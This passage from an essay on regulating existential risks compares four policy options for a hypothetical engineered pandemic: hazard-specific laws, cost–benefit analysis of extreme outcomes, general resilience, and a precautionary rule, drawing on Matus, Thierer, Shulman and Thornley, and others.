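- They can come from chains of connected failures as well as from single disasters.
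- They cross from one system to another, while most regulators watch only one.
- They provoke responses based on fear.

A failure in finance could end the funding for environmental protection, and a financial regulator might not consider this risk part of its job. Links between systems also make any calculation of the risk speculative. Members of the public may ask whether something is absolutely safe, which a regulator who works with probabilities cannot answer. Some people will make their own plans for survival, while others will deny that the danger exists. Public attention also shifts quickly, so work on a threat that dominates the news one year may have little support for funding the next.

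Matus concludes that existential risks deserve specific attention in research and practice, but does not propose a legal category or a new regulator. The article calls for much more work on how regulation could deal with links between systems. Separate mandates give regulators a good reason to coordinate, but they could do that without a separate category.

The article's broad definition also illustrates Thierer's complaint. People disagree about what makes a good life, as Matus acknowledges, so almost any large social change could threaten somebody's way of life. A legal definition would need to leave out threats to a way of life.

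### Four alternatives for one pandemic

Biotechnology may make it possible to create weapons more dangerous than any disease people have faced, according to *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies*. Suppose a small group engineers a virus that spreads before people feel ill and kills one in ten of those it infects. If it infected everyone, about 800 million people would die, and many more might die if food, water and power supplies failed. Governments could prepare for such a pandemic in at least four ways without creating a category for threats to civilisation.

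One alternative is a stricter law for each hazard. Thierer prefers to build on existing laws and norms. For the virus, governments could license laboratories, require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders and customers, and appoint inspectors for the biological weapons convention. They could also ban the most dangerous experiments. Cremer and Kemp think researchers dismiss bans too easily, and say the 1976 treaty on hostile uses of environmental modification appears to have curbed research on weather weapons.

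Such laws put duties on the people best able to prevent the disaster, but would do little once the virus was spreading. A group that worked in secret or in a country with weak laws could avoid them, and a new technology would have no such law until somebody noticed the danger. This approach can work without a wider category if lawmakers judge each hazard separately. But if they look for every hazard that could end civilisation and give each one a stricter law, they have created the category informally.

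Another way is to keep ordinary cost–benefit analysis and include the worst outcomes, as Shulman and Thornley do. Suppose the virus would kill a tenth of the 340 million people in the US. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $340 trillion. A programme costing $1 billion a year would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of the pandemic by about 3 in a million. If a breakdown of food and power supplies raised the deaths to half the population, a cut of about 0.6 in a million would be enough.

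The difficulty with this method, which Tokson (2024) describes in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, is that a regulator's scientists might warn that a new technology could do enormous harm but be unable to say how likely that is. A break-even figure such as 3 in a million reduces this problem. The method also leaves out deaths abroad unless the government decides to count them, and it has no effect if no agency has to do the analysis.

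Including every extreme outcome would let far-fetched dangers outweigh everything else, much as infinite losses do, so Cremer and Kemp suggest a plausibility threshold. Officials would also have to decide which rules needed the extra analysis, because it would waste time on most of them. A test of plausibility and size would bring back much of the separate category.

A government could instead invest in general resilience, which helps in a disaster whatever its cause. It would keep reserves of food, fuel and protective equipment, train spare staff for power stations and water plants, and make sure hospitals could take more patients. Resilience matters especially for the engineered virus because it would still help if prevention failed or the attackers used an unexpected germ.

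Matus doubts that governments can design resilience for a whole society. Engineers can try to measure it on an oil platform, but a country faces failures that spread between systems. Resilience also depends on trust and public money, both of which may be scarce. People helped each other after the earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, but they could also expect help from outside. General reserves would not produce a vaccine or prevent a virus from escaping.

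Planners would also have to decide how large a disaster to prepare for. Reserves for a three-week power cut would run out early in an 18-month pandemic. If the government required providers to keep essential services running with half their workers dead or absent, it would set a special standard for extreme disasters, even if the law never mentioned civilisation.

The last alternative is a precautionary rule for irreversible global harm, similar to the one Taleb and colleagues defend. Scientists who wanted to make a virus more contagious would have to show with near certainty that it could not cause a worldwide disaster. Most such experiments would probably stop. The rule would not stop attackers, who would not ask for permission, and it would not help anyone survive a natural pandemic. It might also block research that could lead to a vaccine.

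Thierer warns that precaution has hidden drawbacks, such as products that are never made and fewer chances to learn by trial and error, but accepts that some precaution may be necessary for particular uses of technology, including lethal autonomous weapons, whose dangers are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic". Those criteria are close to a test for which risks belong in a separate category. The precautionary rule itself creates such a category, because it applies a special burden of proof to a defined class of harm.

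| Alternative | Main requirement | What it would miss in this pandemic | Does the category return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter law for each hazard | Licences, checks on DNA orders, inspections | Secret laboratories; the response after release | Only if lawmakers choose hazards by their threat to civilisation |
| Cost–benefit analysis with extremes | Estimates or break-even figures for the worst outcomes | Deaths abroad, unless officials count them; threats no agency has to analyse | Partly, through the test for when to include extremes |
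| General resilience | Reserves, spare staff and backup systems | Prevention; a vaccine for the new virus | Partly, if planners set a special standard for extreme disasters |
| Precautionary rule | Proof of safety before dangerous research | Deliberate attacks; natural outbreaks | Yes |

A government could combine the first three. Laboratory laws would make the pandemic less likely, reserves would limit the damage, and cost–benefit analysis would help officials decide how much to spend on each. They would still have to choose which hazards need stricter laws, when to analyse extreme outcomes and how large a disaster the reserves should cover. Each department could make these choices itself, as many do now, or Parliament or Congress could set one test for all departments.
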